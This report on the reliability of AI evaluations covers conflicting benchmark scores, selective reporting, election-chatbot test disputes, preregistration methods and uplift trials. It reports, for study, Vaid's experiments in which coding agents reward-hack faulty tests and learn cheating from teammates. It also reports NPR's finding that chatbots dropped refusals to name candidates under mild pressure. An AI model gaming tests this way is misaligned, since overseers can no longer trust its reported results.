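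Some of the 94 disagreements may also come from comparing different models or tests with similar names. The project checked its name-matching software on 200 examples of each type, and the software was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of measures and only 77.4% of benchmarks. The audit's example of a large disagreement may compare different sizes of the same model. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, while the evaluator Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in sizes from 1 to 90 billion parameters, and a gap of 41 points is about what one would expect between a small version and a large one.

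### Different scores on the same test

Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The scores ranged from 84.7% on LLM Stats, a website that collects results, to 98.9% from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Chance can't account for a 14-point gap on 500 problems, and readers can't tell what caused it without knowing the settings used for each test.

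Researchers have traced the cause in a few cases. A team at Hugging Face found that LLaMA 65B's two conflicting MMLU scores came from different harnesses. Stanford University's HELM produced the 63.7, and lm-eval-harness produced the 48.8. Even on a multiple-choice test, one harness may check which letter the model writes, while another compares the probabilities the model assigns to the full text of each option. IBM Research says that scores on nominally identical tests can vary by as much as 20 percentage points.

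Two numbers may also share a name without being the same quantity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. It is calculated from the model's total prediction error, *L*, and the length of the text, *N*:

perplexity = e^(*L* / *N*)

Some programs count the text's length in words and others in tokens, the shorter pieces of text that models process. For Llama-2-7B on one standard text, *Every Eval Ever* reports a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, both calculated from the same total error. Someone who knew only that both figures were perplexities might conclude that one version of the model was much worse. An analyst who knows both lengths can convert one figure into the other, but cannot do the same for the two MMLU scores.

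For agents, the software around the model affects results at least as much as the scoring does. A scaffold is the program that gives a model its tools and feeds the results of each step back to it. *Every Eval Ever* includes results for two Anthropic models on the hard version of CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the findings of published research. With the scaffold Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% and the older Opus 4.1 scored 42.2%. With another scaffold, CORE-Agent, Opus 4.1 did better, scoring 51.1% to Opus 4.5's 42.2%.

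An evaluator who used Claude Code would report a big jump in ability between the two models, and one who used CORE-Agent would report none. The benchmark has only 45 tasks, so the older model's nine-point lead with CORE-Agent could easily be chance, but the newer model's 36-point lead with Claude Code is unlikely to be. Many tests of dangerous abilities, including the cyber ranges, also involve agents, so two evaluators who used different scaffolds could disagree about whether a new model was more dangerous than its predecessor.

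Evaluators can get different results even with the same harness and instructions. *Every Eval Ever* reran three older open models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the new scores with the official ones, question by question. Most of the 42 scores matched, but a few did not, and the largest differences could be explained.

The official run and the rerun of a benchmark on matching product listings each had 1,000 questions, numbered the same way, but they shared no questions. A newer version of a common data-processing library had put the rows in a different order, so the same instructions selected different products. This affected all three models. Anyone who matched the results by question number would have compared answers to unrelated questions without noticing.

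On a reasoning benchmark, the official score for one model, Pythia, included many zeros because its recorded answers were blank. The model had produced text, but each answer began with a line break, which the system treated as a signal to stop. In the rerun, which used different hosting software, the answers were not blank and some earned points. The official zeros therefore resulted from a formatting problem. A safety test could go wrong in the same way, but blank answers to dangerous requests might look like good behaviour.

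On a third benchmark, about 92% of the scores matched for each model. Some variation was to be expected because the instructions made the answers random by design.

The team could find these causes because HELM publishes the model's answer to every question. With only the average scores, they would have seen that some results differed but had little chance of finding out why. The rerun also used small models and questions with a single reply. Results from agents are probably harder to reproduce, because agents take many steps and an early difference can change everything that follows.

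### Results that stay private

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a rating for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said any developer was welcome to submit more models.

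Choosing the best of many scores biases the result upward even if every vote is honest. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating will be, on average, about 20 points above the true value. Developers have good reasons to try many versions and release the best one. The bias arises when they publish the same score they used to choose the version, and they could remove it by testing that version again with fresh votes. Readers of the leaderboard could not correct for the bias because they didn't know how many versions the company had tried.

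Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, not safety, and it is unclear how common the same practice is in safety testing. Developers publish their safety results mainly in system cards or model cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe how they tested it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have an incentive to present their models favourably and may disclose selectively. It treats this as a general weakness of rules that rely on disclosure, and suggests outside audits and independent tests as a check. Its argument is based on incentives, and it does not estimate how many results are missing.

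A developer could keep its promises about sharing evaluation results and still leave out an unfavourable test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' published policies for managing serious risks, and gives Nvidia 50% for its commitment to share evaluation results. Nvidia says that it stores "all relevant data from the risk evaluation process" in its model cards, but it does not specifically promise to include the results. It would notify other developers of a severe hazard, but makes no such commitment to governments.

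Outsiders can't measure how many AI safety results go unreported, because they have no complete list of the evaluations a developer has run. Turner and colleagues could count the unpublished antidepressant trials only because the FDA had a complete list of trials. Readers of system cards can see that a test in one card is absent from the next, but not whether the developer dropped the test, ran it and disliked the result, or replaced it with a better one. The evidence for selective reporting is much weaker in AI safety than in medicine, mainly because nobody has been able to collect it.

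### A dispute over election answers

People can still disagree about what a published result means if they disagree about the test conditions. Such a dispute arose just before the US midterm elections of November 2026, when the broadcaster NPR reported that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The story drew on a study of seven chatbots by the firm Dewey Square Group for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good.

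Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in October, 13.9% of chatbot answers about how, when and where to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten.

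Anthropic objected to the method because the researchers had done part of the study through an API, the interface software developers use to connect their own programs to a model. A spokesperson said that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active there. The nonprofit replied that it had tested Claude through both the API and the website and found the answers comparable.

This objection could change the results substantially. If every chatbot answered the same number of questions, and Claude's error rate on the website were the same as ChatGPT's, the overall rate would fall from 13.9% to about 10.6%, and Claude would no longer be the worst of the seven. But Anthropic said only that safeguards may have been off, and the nonprofit described its comparison as internal. To settle the question, someone would need to publish both sets of answers, with the same questions asked on the same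 days.

The API result would be worth knowing even if the website did better, because other companies build products on the API and their users may also ask about voting. But it doesn't measure how the website performs. The UK AI Security Institute said openly that it had switched off GPT-6 Astra's cyber safeguards, whereas in the election study the evaluator and developer disagreed afterwards about whether the results described the public product.

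Before the 2024 election, about 50 election officials, researchers and other experts tested five AI models through developer interfaces and rated half of the answers inaccurate. The organisers warned in the Las Vegas Sun that these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the chatbot websites.

NPR also ran its own test, which led to a disagreement about elicitation. Its reporters posed as three New York voters (a liberal, a conservative and an independent) and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry and asked again, four of the five gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative, usually after two or three prompts, but none gave a list to the independent. OpenAI replied that the experiment "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response" and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. OpenAI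 may well be right about typical use, but NPR was testing whether the refusals would hold under mild pressure.

Anthropic responded with a figure for actual use. Requests for whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude during a week in late September. The company had analysed 250,000 conversations from that week, and 0.51% of the US ones were about elections or voting, according to its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). On Election Day that share was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), which adds that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures. The September figure was therefore a poor guide to how often voters would ask such questions on Election Day. NPR's reporters had asked about races for governor, attorney general, comptroller and the state legislature,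 but not about judges or ballot measures.

At least two other groups tested chatbots on election questions ahead of the 2026 midterms, and their results can't be pooled with these. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI search connected voters with authoritative information less than half the time.

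Forum AI found errors in 36% of chatbots' election answers in May, and the Dewey Square study found an error rate of 13.9% in October. The difference doesn't show that chatbots improved, because Forum AI asked about political news as well as voting procedures, used a different set of chatbots and counted any factual error. ChatGPT was in all three studies, so its results might have been comparable if the researchers had shared even a small set of questions and a definition of an error.

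One of the products also changed while researchers were testing it. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* notes that around 2 February 2026 Google's AI search began to replace its written summaries with plain lists of links, more often for election questions than for others. The centre had collected its first 497 answers, 216 of them from Google, in September and October 2025. Anyone who put the same questions to Google after the change would often have received links instead of a summary.

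## What would preregistering an AI evaluation involve, and what would it prevent?

If AI evaluators registered a dated plan before testing, readers could see whether they later changed the main measure, dropped tasks or moved a threshold, as they can with registered clinical trials. AI evaluators need some extra rules, because most of their tests are inexpensive enough to run in secret before registering a plan, and some of their tasks have to stay confidential. Preregistration can't fix a badly designed test or reveal a test that nobody registered.

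### How many results one test can produce

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model can break into computer systems. The table lists seven choices the evaluator has to make, with a few reasonable options for each.

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Short, detailed, or with a worked example | 3 |
| Tools | Command line only, or with hacking software added | 2 |
| Attempts at each task | One, three or ten | 3 |
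| Scorer | Full solutions only, or partial credit | 2 |
| Task subset | All tasks, all but the faulty ones, or only the hard ones | 3 |
| Model snapshot (saved version) | Earlier or later | 2 |
| Stopping point | 30 messages or 100 | 2 |

Multiplying the options (3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2) gives 432 different analyses, any of which the evaluator could defend. Their results could differ a great deal, although they would be related, unlike the results of 432 separate experiments. Someone who reads only the published result can't tell whether the evaluator tried one combination or a hundred.

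*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists 31 choices of this kind. Some are easy to overlook, such as whether to retry a failed response, how to count refusals and how much computing to allow. To show how much these choices matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The experiment had 2,430 versions, one for each combination of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and the answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers.

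On the scale Vaccaro used, zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The 2,430 results ranged from below zero to above 1, so a researcher could have reported that models anchor like people, that they don't anchor at all, or that they move away from the anchor. Part of this spread reflects real differences between models and between questions, which a careful study would report separately. But a researcher could also pick three models that happened to agree and present their agreement as proof that the finding was robust.

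### PREP-Eval, stage by stage

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, gives the most detailed procedure for preregistering AI evaluations. The procedure is adapted from a standard one for data-mining projects and has six phases, each with a checklist.

In the first phase, evaluators state why they are running the test, what exactly they are testing, and what would count as success, including how much uncertainty they can accept. They also list their budget, staff, access to the model, and the problems they expect. Carro and colleagues separate the purpose of a project from its technical objectives because many evaluators decide what to measure without saying what the measurement is for.

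Evaluators then design the test by comparing existing methods, choosing one or building their own, and specifying the analysis. They must give a better reason for their choice than a benchmark's popularity, which is the main reason some of the largest developers give in recent system cards, according to Carro and colleagues. In the same cards, the developers disclose very little about whether they ran other tests and left them out.

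The third phase is the project plan. Once the team has agreed on it, the evaluators submit everything written so far to a repository that records the date. They can remove sensitive details and keep the registration private, sharing it only with a review board or another trusted party.

In the fourth phase, the evaluators set up the test, pilot it and then run it in full, recording the model version, the settings and any errors. If the pilot reveals a problem, they can change the protocol as long as they document the change. In the fifth phase, they analyze the results by carrying out the planned calculations, checking their assumptions and looking into anything unexpected.

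Finally, evaluators draw conclusions, review how the process went and complete the registration with a final report that explains every deviation from the plan. Carro and colleagues consider the initial registration and this final report the desirable minimum. Evaluators may return to an earlier phase at any point, but the original plan stays on record.

Carro and colleagues applied their checklist to a published 2023 red-teaming study, in which researchers deliberately attacked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, by looking for prompts that made it say false things. Ordinary prompts led to obviously false statements 30% of the time, and the researchers' prompts raised this to 74%. In the PREP-Eval version, the target was more than 70%. But nobody had registered the study, so readers can't tell whether anyone chose that target before seeing the 74%.

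A plan might also have prevented two gaps in the study. First, the study gave no margin of error for these rates. If the 74% came from 100 completions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 83%, so the true rate could have been below the target. Second, the researchers wanted varied prompts but had no measure of variety to apply to the final set, and most of the successful prompts were about American politics or Russia. A checklist that requires a success criterion for each goal would have exposed this problem before they collected any data.

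PREP-Eval has rarely been used outside its authors' own examples, so there is no evidence yet that it improves evaluations. Carro and colleagues advise against it for very urgent tests, purely exploratory work and routine tests with settled methods. They accept that it takes more work at the start but argue that planning avoids expensive mistakes later. According to them, the UK AI Security Institute uses preregistration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining quality.

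### A cyber test as an example

Suppose a government institute wants to know whether a developer's next model can break into small company networks without help. The institute has built 140 simulated networks and set aside 100 for the final test. Its registered plan might contain the following.

| Item | What the institute registers |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact snapshot, with cyber safeguards switched off |
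| Prompt and tools | The full text of the prompt and a list of all software |
| Limits | Three attempts per network, with 200 messages and $10 of computing for each attempt |
| Main measure | Share of the 100 networks the model breaks into at least once |
| Scoring | An automatic check, after which two staff members read each successful attempt and reject any that used leaked answers |
| Technical failures | One rerun if a network crashes |
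| Stopping point | After all 300 attempts, whatever the early results |
| Decision rule | Recommend stronger safeguards if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is above 50% |

Staff can still do work that isn't in the plan, as long as they report it separately from the main result. For example, they can read the transcripts to find out where the model got stuck, give it a bigger budget in extra runs, or follow up on strange behaviour. The plan can also contain conditional rules for expected problems. Vaccaro's example is a researcher who will switch to harder questions from a backup set if a pilot shows more than 90% accuracy. Following such a rule is not a deviation, because the researcher wrote it down in advance.

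Suppose the model breaks into 41 of the 100 networks. The confidence interval runs from about 31% to 51%, so the institute has to recommend stronger safeguards. If the model succeeded on two of its three attempts at each of those 41 networks, its average success rate per attempt would be only 27%, with an interval that ends at about 34%. If the institute reported that average as its main result, it would no longer have to recommend stronger safeguards, but anyone with the plan could spot the outcome switching.

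Other deviations are harmless or even necessary. The institute might discover afterwards that a fault had made six of the networks impossible to break into. Leaving them out raises the score to 41 of 94, or 44%, with an interval from about 34% to 54%. The institute should publish both figures and explain the change, so that readers can see that the recommendation stays the same.

It also matters who proposed a change and when. *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) requires every amendment to state whether the person who proposed it had already seen the relevant results. If so, the researchers must report the results under both the old and the new rule. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), which reports a series of machine-learning experiments, goes further and fixes the wording of the conclusions in advance, with one version for success and another for failure. Its first three experiments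 missed their registered thresholds, and the researchers reported the failures.

Too many amendments can make a preregistered plan hard to use. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) lists 147 for a single project. Keeping such a list is good practice, but few readers will check 147 entries. The paper also mentions the amendments that affect a hypothesis next to the relevant result, which is more helpful than a long log at the end.

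### Elicitation needs trial and error

Evaluators often object that they can't write the best prompt or choose the best tools before they have worked with the model. If they had to decide everything before testing began, they would underestimate what the model can do, which is a serious mistake in a test for dangerous abilities.

They can solve this by dividing the tasks. In the cyber example, the institute would first register an effort budget, such as 300 hours of staff time and $20,000 of computing. It would then practice on the 40 spare networks, changing the prompts and tools as often as it liked. When the budget ran out, it would lock the protocol, add the final version to the registry and only then run the evaluation on the 100 held-back networks.

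The held-back tasks are needed because the best of many scores is partly luck, as with the private versions on Chatbot Arena. If the institute tried 20 equally good prompts, each with a 40% chance of success on any network, the highest-scoring one would succeed on about 54% of the 40 practice networks but only about 40% of new ones.

Machine-learning researchers already use a similar division when they keep test data apart from training data. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* describes a registration form that follows the same order. Researchers fill in the question, data and measures before they train a model, and the final method after training but before they open the test data. Jessica Hullman and her colleagues tried the form with six doctoral students. Even though the researchers had just explained the purpose of preregistration, three students said they would have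 responded to a disappointing test score in ways that could have made the result unreliable, such as adjusting the model and running it on the test data again.

Dividing the tasks is harder when a test consists of one large scenario. A separate practice version of Zero Energy, for example, would be expensive to build. Evaluators can instead practise on other models. For *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of the damage AI agents can do, researchers tuned their method on four models, locked it and then tested it on three models they had not yet used. They also named a substitute in case one of the three didn't work. In a review, they noticed that the first version of their plan left five choices open, and they settled these in the second version. The drawback for safety tests is that the best prompt for an old model may not be the best for a new one.

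Preregistering an effort budget doesn't ensure that the effort is adequate. A developer that wants a low score could register a weak test, with a poor prompt and only one attempt per task, and then follow the plan perfectly. Readers would see how little effort the developer had planned, but somebody would still have to decide how much is enough. If the evaluator finds a much better technique after locking the protocol, it should also report the higher score. The registered score is the fairer comparison with other models tested the same way, but the higher score may matter more for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

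### Running the test before registering it

A more serious objection is that evaluators can run a test cheaply and see the score before they register a plan. Vaccaro cites economists who doubted that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make preregistration more necessary, because researchers can easily try many versions until one works. Sharing the code lets other people repeat the published version, but it doesn't show them which versions the researchers abandoned.

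Vaccaro's registration form therefore includes questions about how many prompts researchers tried, which models they tested and whether early results influenced the hypothesis. Carro and colleagues suggest that public registration also discourages cheating, because reviewers might ask for changes to a plan that the evaluator has secretly already carried out. This deterrent only works if somebody reviews the plan. Both safeguards depend partly on honesty, and Hullman likewise calls the form for predictive models "still an honor system".

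A plan's registration date also doesn't always show that the plan came before the results. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, states that its plan was registered before the paper was posted online, but the researchers could already have had their results when they registered it.

A stronger method is to register a test for a model that doesn't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026, Johns Hopkins and Carnegie Mellon) proposes this as a remedy for p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. The researcher develops the test on current models, registers it with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs it on the first qualifying model released. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply, and should cover what happens if that model gives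 unusable answers.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, models judged whether each of 100 scientific reviews was written by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the true share of AI-written reviews was presumably zero. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer in about half of the pairs. They used 20 models from four companies and 11 configurations, which differed in the prompt, the settings or the number of items judged at once.

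A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model called at least 3% of the reviews AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs. Most of these configurations failed when reused on the next model to be released: 17 of 23 (74%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (73%) for the diaries.

The researchers also followed their own advice by registering the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first qualifying model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out. Six of the seven configurations that had hacked the previous model failed on the new one.

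The diary result is less impressive than it looks because the 53% threshold is low. A model that guessed at random would reach it about 31% of the time with 100 pairs. In the study's own table, 24% of all usable diary results reached the threshold, so a configuration chosen at random would have failed about 76% of the time. Many of the 44 hacks were probably luck, which wouldn't carry over to the next model. Only two reached 59%, the level at which Thomas and colleagues say a standard test would find a significant effect, and neither reached it again on the next model.

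The reviews give better evidence about real hacks. Only about 12% of usable results reached the 3% threshold, but hacks worked again on the next model 26% of the time. So some configurations pushed successive models in the same direction, and registration would not have stopped those. When the researchers imagined a cheat who chose the most promising configuration, at least 60% of hacks still failed.

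The method did not seem to hide real effects. When Thomas and colleagues built artificial sets of diaries in which the second day really was lower more often, a test on the next model detected the difference about as reliably as a repeat test on the same model. Waiting for a new model without registering would not have helped much, since four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one configuration. Someone who registered on a random day would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next model.

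These were labelling tasks, not safety tests, but outside evaluators could use the same method. It works less well for developers, who have their own models long before the public does. A developer would have to register before it first tested the new snapshot, and an outside body would need access to its computer logs to confirm this. The same applies to an evaluator with early access. In the cyber example, the institute could register its main measure and decision rule before the developer hands over the model, so the test would not delay the release.

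### Unplanned discoveries

Evaluators sometimes find dangerous behaviour that nobody thought to look for, and a strict plan might discourage them from exploring. Vaccaro, like Carro and colleagues, allows exploration but asks researchers to label it, so readers can distinguish a test of a prediction from a pattern someone noticed afterwards.

Preregistration hardly matters for some safety findings. If a model breaks into a real company's network once, that shows it can, and the evaluator should report the break-in immediately, whether or not it was in the plan. Preregistration matters more for claims about how often something happens, whether one model is safer than another, or whether a danger is absent. An evaluator who notices a new problem can publish the example first and then register a second test to measure how common it is.

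The plan for *No Task Fails Every Time*, for example, classed tests of leading models as exploratory. When the researchers later tested two of Anthropic's Claude models, they used the same method and reported the results in full, but left them out of every total they used to test their hypotheses.

### Sealed plans for secret tests

Some plans have to stay secret because details of a test for biological weapons could help an attacker, and a developer could train its model on published tasks. An evaluator can still prove when it wrote a plan by sealing it with a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that a program computes from the file. Under the common SHA-256 standard, the code is 64 characters long. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, and changing a single comma makes it completely different. In practice, nobody can reconstruct the text from the fingerprint.

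The evaluator publishes the fingerprint before the test and the plan afterwards. Anyone can then run the same program on the plan and check that the fingerprints match. If the plan is short and predictable, someone could discover the text early by fingerprinting likely versions until one matches, so the evaluator should add a long random string to the file before computing its fingerprint.

A fingerprint alone is not enough, because the evaluator could refuse to reveal the plan if it disliked the result. The evaluator should also give the full text to a trusted body, such as a government institute or an independent review board. If the tasks can never be published, that body can compare the plan with the final report and announce whether they match. PREP-Eval allows for this kind of private registration but does not specify who should receive the plans.

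At least one working system for preregistering evaluations exists. PRML is free software made by a small Estonian company and described on a fundraising page on Manifund, a site where donors support research projects. The evaluator enters nine items, such as the measure, the threshold and the dataset, and the software seals them and gets a timestamp from an independent authority. It works with the *Inspect* software. According to the page, PRML can't show that a result is correct, and it doesn't yet have a standard way to link a sealed plan to the run that followed. An evaluator could therefore still run the test first and seal the plan later.

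A Singapore government programme for testing AI products asks participants to publish their pass thresholds. The developer of PRML read all 29 case studies the programme has published, and a reader could work out the rule for passing in only three. The developer is raising money to solve this problem and may have judged the reports strictly, but has published each assessment online. Hardly anyone uses PRML so far. Official interest in the idea is growing, and a draft guide from NIST (AI 800-2) compares setting criteria in advance to scientific preregistration. One testing firm told the developer that its contracts already fix the criteria before a test begins. If that is common, the firm's clients may not need a sealed plan, but outsiders who never see the contract still would.

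Sealing also makes a new kind of cheating possible. An evaluator could seal 20 plans, each with a different main measure, run the test and open only the plan whose measure gave the most convenient result. The fingerprint would match and the date would be genuine. If the measures were independent and each had a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%.

A numbering rule closes this loophole. The registry numbers each evaluator's plans consecutively and publishes how many there are for each model. By a fixed date, the evaluator has to report a result for every plan or explain why it abandoned the test. If an evaluator with 20 plans opens plan 14 and doesn't report on the other 19, everyone can see that they are missing.

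Statisticians can also discourage evaluators from sealing extra plans. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) does this in its protocol for testing whether AI agents have made real discoveries. The protocol sets a total allowance for false alarms in advance, and every test an evaluator starts uses up part of it, even if the evaluator never finishes the test. If 20 plans shared a 5% allowance equally, each result would have to meet a 0.25% standard instead of 5%, so sealing extra plans would no longer help the evaluator.

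Existing registries have weaker protections. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted, a site where researchers register studies, blocks nearly identical plans, and that the Open Science Framework eventually makes every plan public. Someone determined to cheat could still use several accounts or registries. The numbering rule therefore works only if the registry checks who its users are and readers disregard plans registered elsewhere.

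### A registry for AI safety experiments

Sealed plans and numbering both need a registry that evaluators use. Thomas and colleagues suggest a public list of all preregistered analyses that rely on language models. An earlier post, *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, considers linking a registry to a journal that would guarantee publication, as with registered reports. Researchers could then avoid repeating failed experiments, and people trying to predict how AI systems behave would have a more complete record.

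The post nevertheless concludes that the idea is probably not worth doing. The registry would lack private work, and reviewers would have to weed out poor experiments, since a failed experiment means little if the researchers ran it badly. If the registry included dangerous research, more people would find it, and if it didn't, the gaps might show a newcomer where to look. The author prefers cheaper measures, such as small grants for writing up negative results.

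These objections apply most strongly to a registry of all safety research. A registry of formal evaluations of leading models would be much smaller, because only a few organisations run them. Sealed entries would hide the dangerous details, but even a title can reveal something, so some entries might need to be listed only as "biological test" and a number. Writing up results would also take less extra work, since evaluators usually produce a report for the developer or government anyway. But private work would remain a problem, because developers run many of the most important tests and have no obvious reason to join a voluntary registry.

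### Seventeen preregistered experiments

Some researchers already preregister large experiments on AI agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether agents learn to cheat from one another. Each agent got instructions not to cheat and a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. In most experiments, some agents could also see a teammate's work, which might include a cheat.

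Before each experiment, Vaid wrote a protocol that fixed the design, the number of agents, the main measure, the comparisons and the analysis code. The protocol also gave a range of expected results for each hypothesis. Vaid chose the number of agents by simulating the experiment with rates from an earlier experiment, and usually chose 84 per condition. Vaid recorded any change made during an experiment in the protocol, with the date and reason.

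Vaid could still learn from one experiment to the next. In the first experiment, only 78% of the submissions that the software flagged as cheating were real cheats. Vaid improved the software, and the figure was above 99% in the next six experiments. Several later experiments tested explanations for earlier surprises. For instance, some agents in the large networks had cheated before any of their neighbours did, so Vaid ran another experiment to test whether team size or seeing teammates fail could explain it. Vaid also pooled the results of several experiments. The paper discloses that this analysis was planned only after the experiments were run, and it treats the tests within each experiment as the main evidence.

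A single author managed all this, so preregistration is practical for large automated experiments. The study can't show whether preregistration made the results more reliable, because there is no unregistered version to compare it with. Outsiders can't yet check the protocols, which Vaid stored in the project's own files and will release when a journal publishes the article. An independent registry would have let readers confirm the dates and count the experiments as soon as the paper appeared.

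## Can studies of how much AI helps people be registered and pooled like clinical trials?

Researchers can register uplift studies, which test how much an AI model helps people with a task, much as they would a drug trial, and at least one large team has. These studies need recruits, staff and often weeks of work, so researchers can't easily run one in secret before registering a plan. Pooling the results is harder than registering the studies, because studies have measured different things and companies often replace their models before the results come out.

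### How an uplift study works

In the simplest design, researchers randomly assign people to two groups. Both groups get the same task and amount of time, but only one gets an AI model. With enough participants, the groups will be similar in skill and motivation, so any difference in their results estimates the model's effect.

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies. The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomised trials. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to almost 5,000, with a median of 110.

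The size of the uplift depends on what the control arm can use instead of the model. Some studies allow only an ordinary internet search, while others provide human experts or other software. The same model will seem to add less if the control arm can ask an expert.

Participants in these studies know which arm they are in, because a chatbot has no equivalent of the lookalike placebo pill that a drug trial can give its control arm. Those with AI may try harder because they expect it to help, and those without it may become discouraged. Researchers can still keep the staff who judge the results from knowing which arm each participant was in.

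Participants in the control group can also cheat more easily than in a drug trial, because anyone with a phone can open a chatbot, while a patient probably can't get hold of an experimental drug. Paskov's interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops, monitoring what they use, and offering an amnesty at the end so that they can admit to breaking the rules.

The treatment may also change. One interviewee working on a cybersecurity study noticed that a model refused more requests after an update. If this happens partway through a study, some participants may get a different treatment from others without the researchers knowing.

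### 153 novices in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory skills that could be misused, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions.

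The 76 people in the control arm could search the internet but not use AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers assigned them to an arm.

The five tasks resembled steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used non-pathogenic materials. Participants got a goal for each task and had to work out the method themselves. The primary outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

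Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was not significant, but the interval is so wide that AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it, so the trial doesn't show that AI made no difference.

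The tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but only nine people succeeded. If AI really doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would have to pool about five trials of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

The secondary results were slightly more favourable to AI. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was significant. For growing cells, the rates were 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI arm was ahead on 21. A statistical model combining all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is only weak evidence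 of a modest benefit.

Hong and colleagues registered the trial on AsPredicted before participants began. They registered a more detailed analysis plan there after the trial started, but before they knew which participants were in which arm. To keep the assignments hidden, two couriers collected samples under code numbers and mixed samples from different arms together before staff tested them.

If the researchers had not registered a primary outcome, they could have chosen a more striking main result. Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded in growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. But the plan had named a different main result, and excluding people who dropped out can make the groups less alike.

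Hong and colleagues replaced their planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. After the trial, they also lowered the pass mark for producing virus to a fifth of the original, because they had given participants too little DNA to work with. Both changes could affect the result, but the researchers disclosed them and made them before they could know which arm would benefit.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models, helped fund the study. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. A dated plan is especially useful in such cases because readers can check that the measures did not change to suit a funder.

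The treatment was less fixed than the plan, because participants got GPT-5 on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, only a few days before it ended. The trial therefore tested the models three companies offered that summer rather than a single model.

### Could any two studies be pooled?

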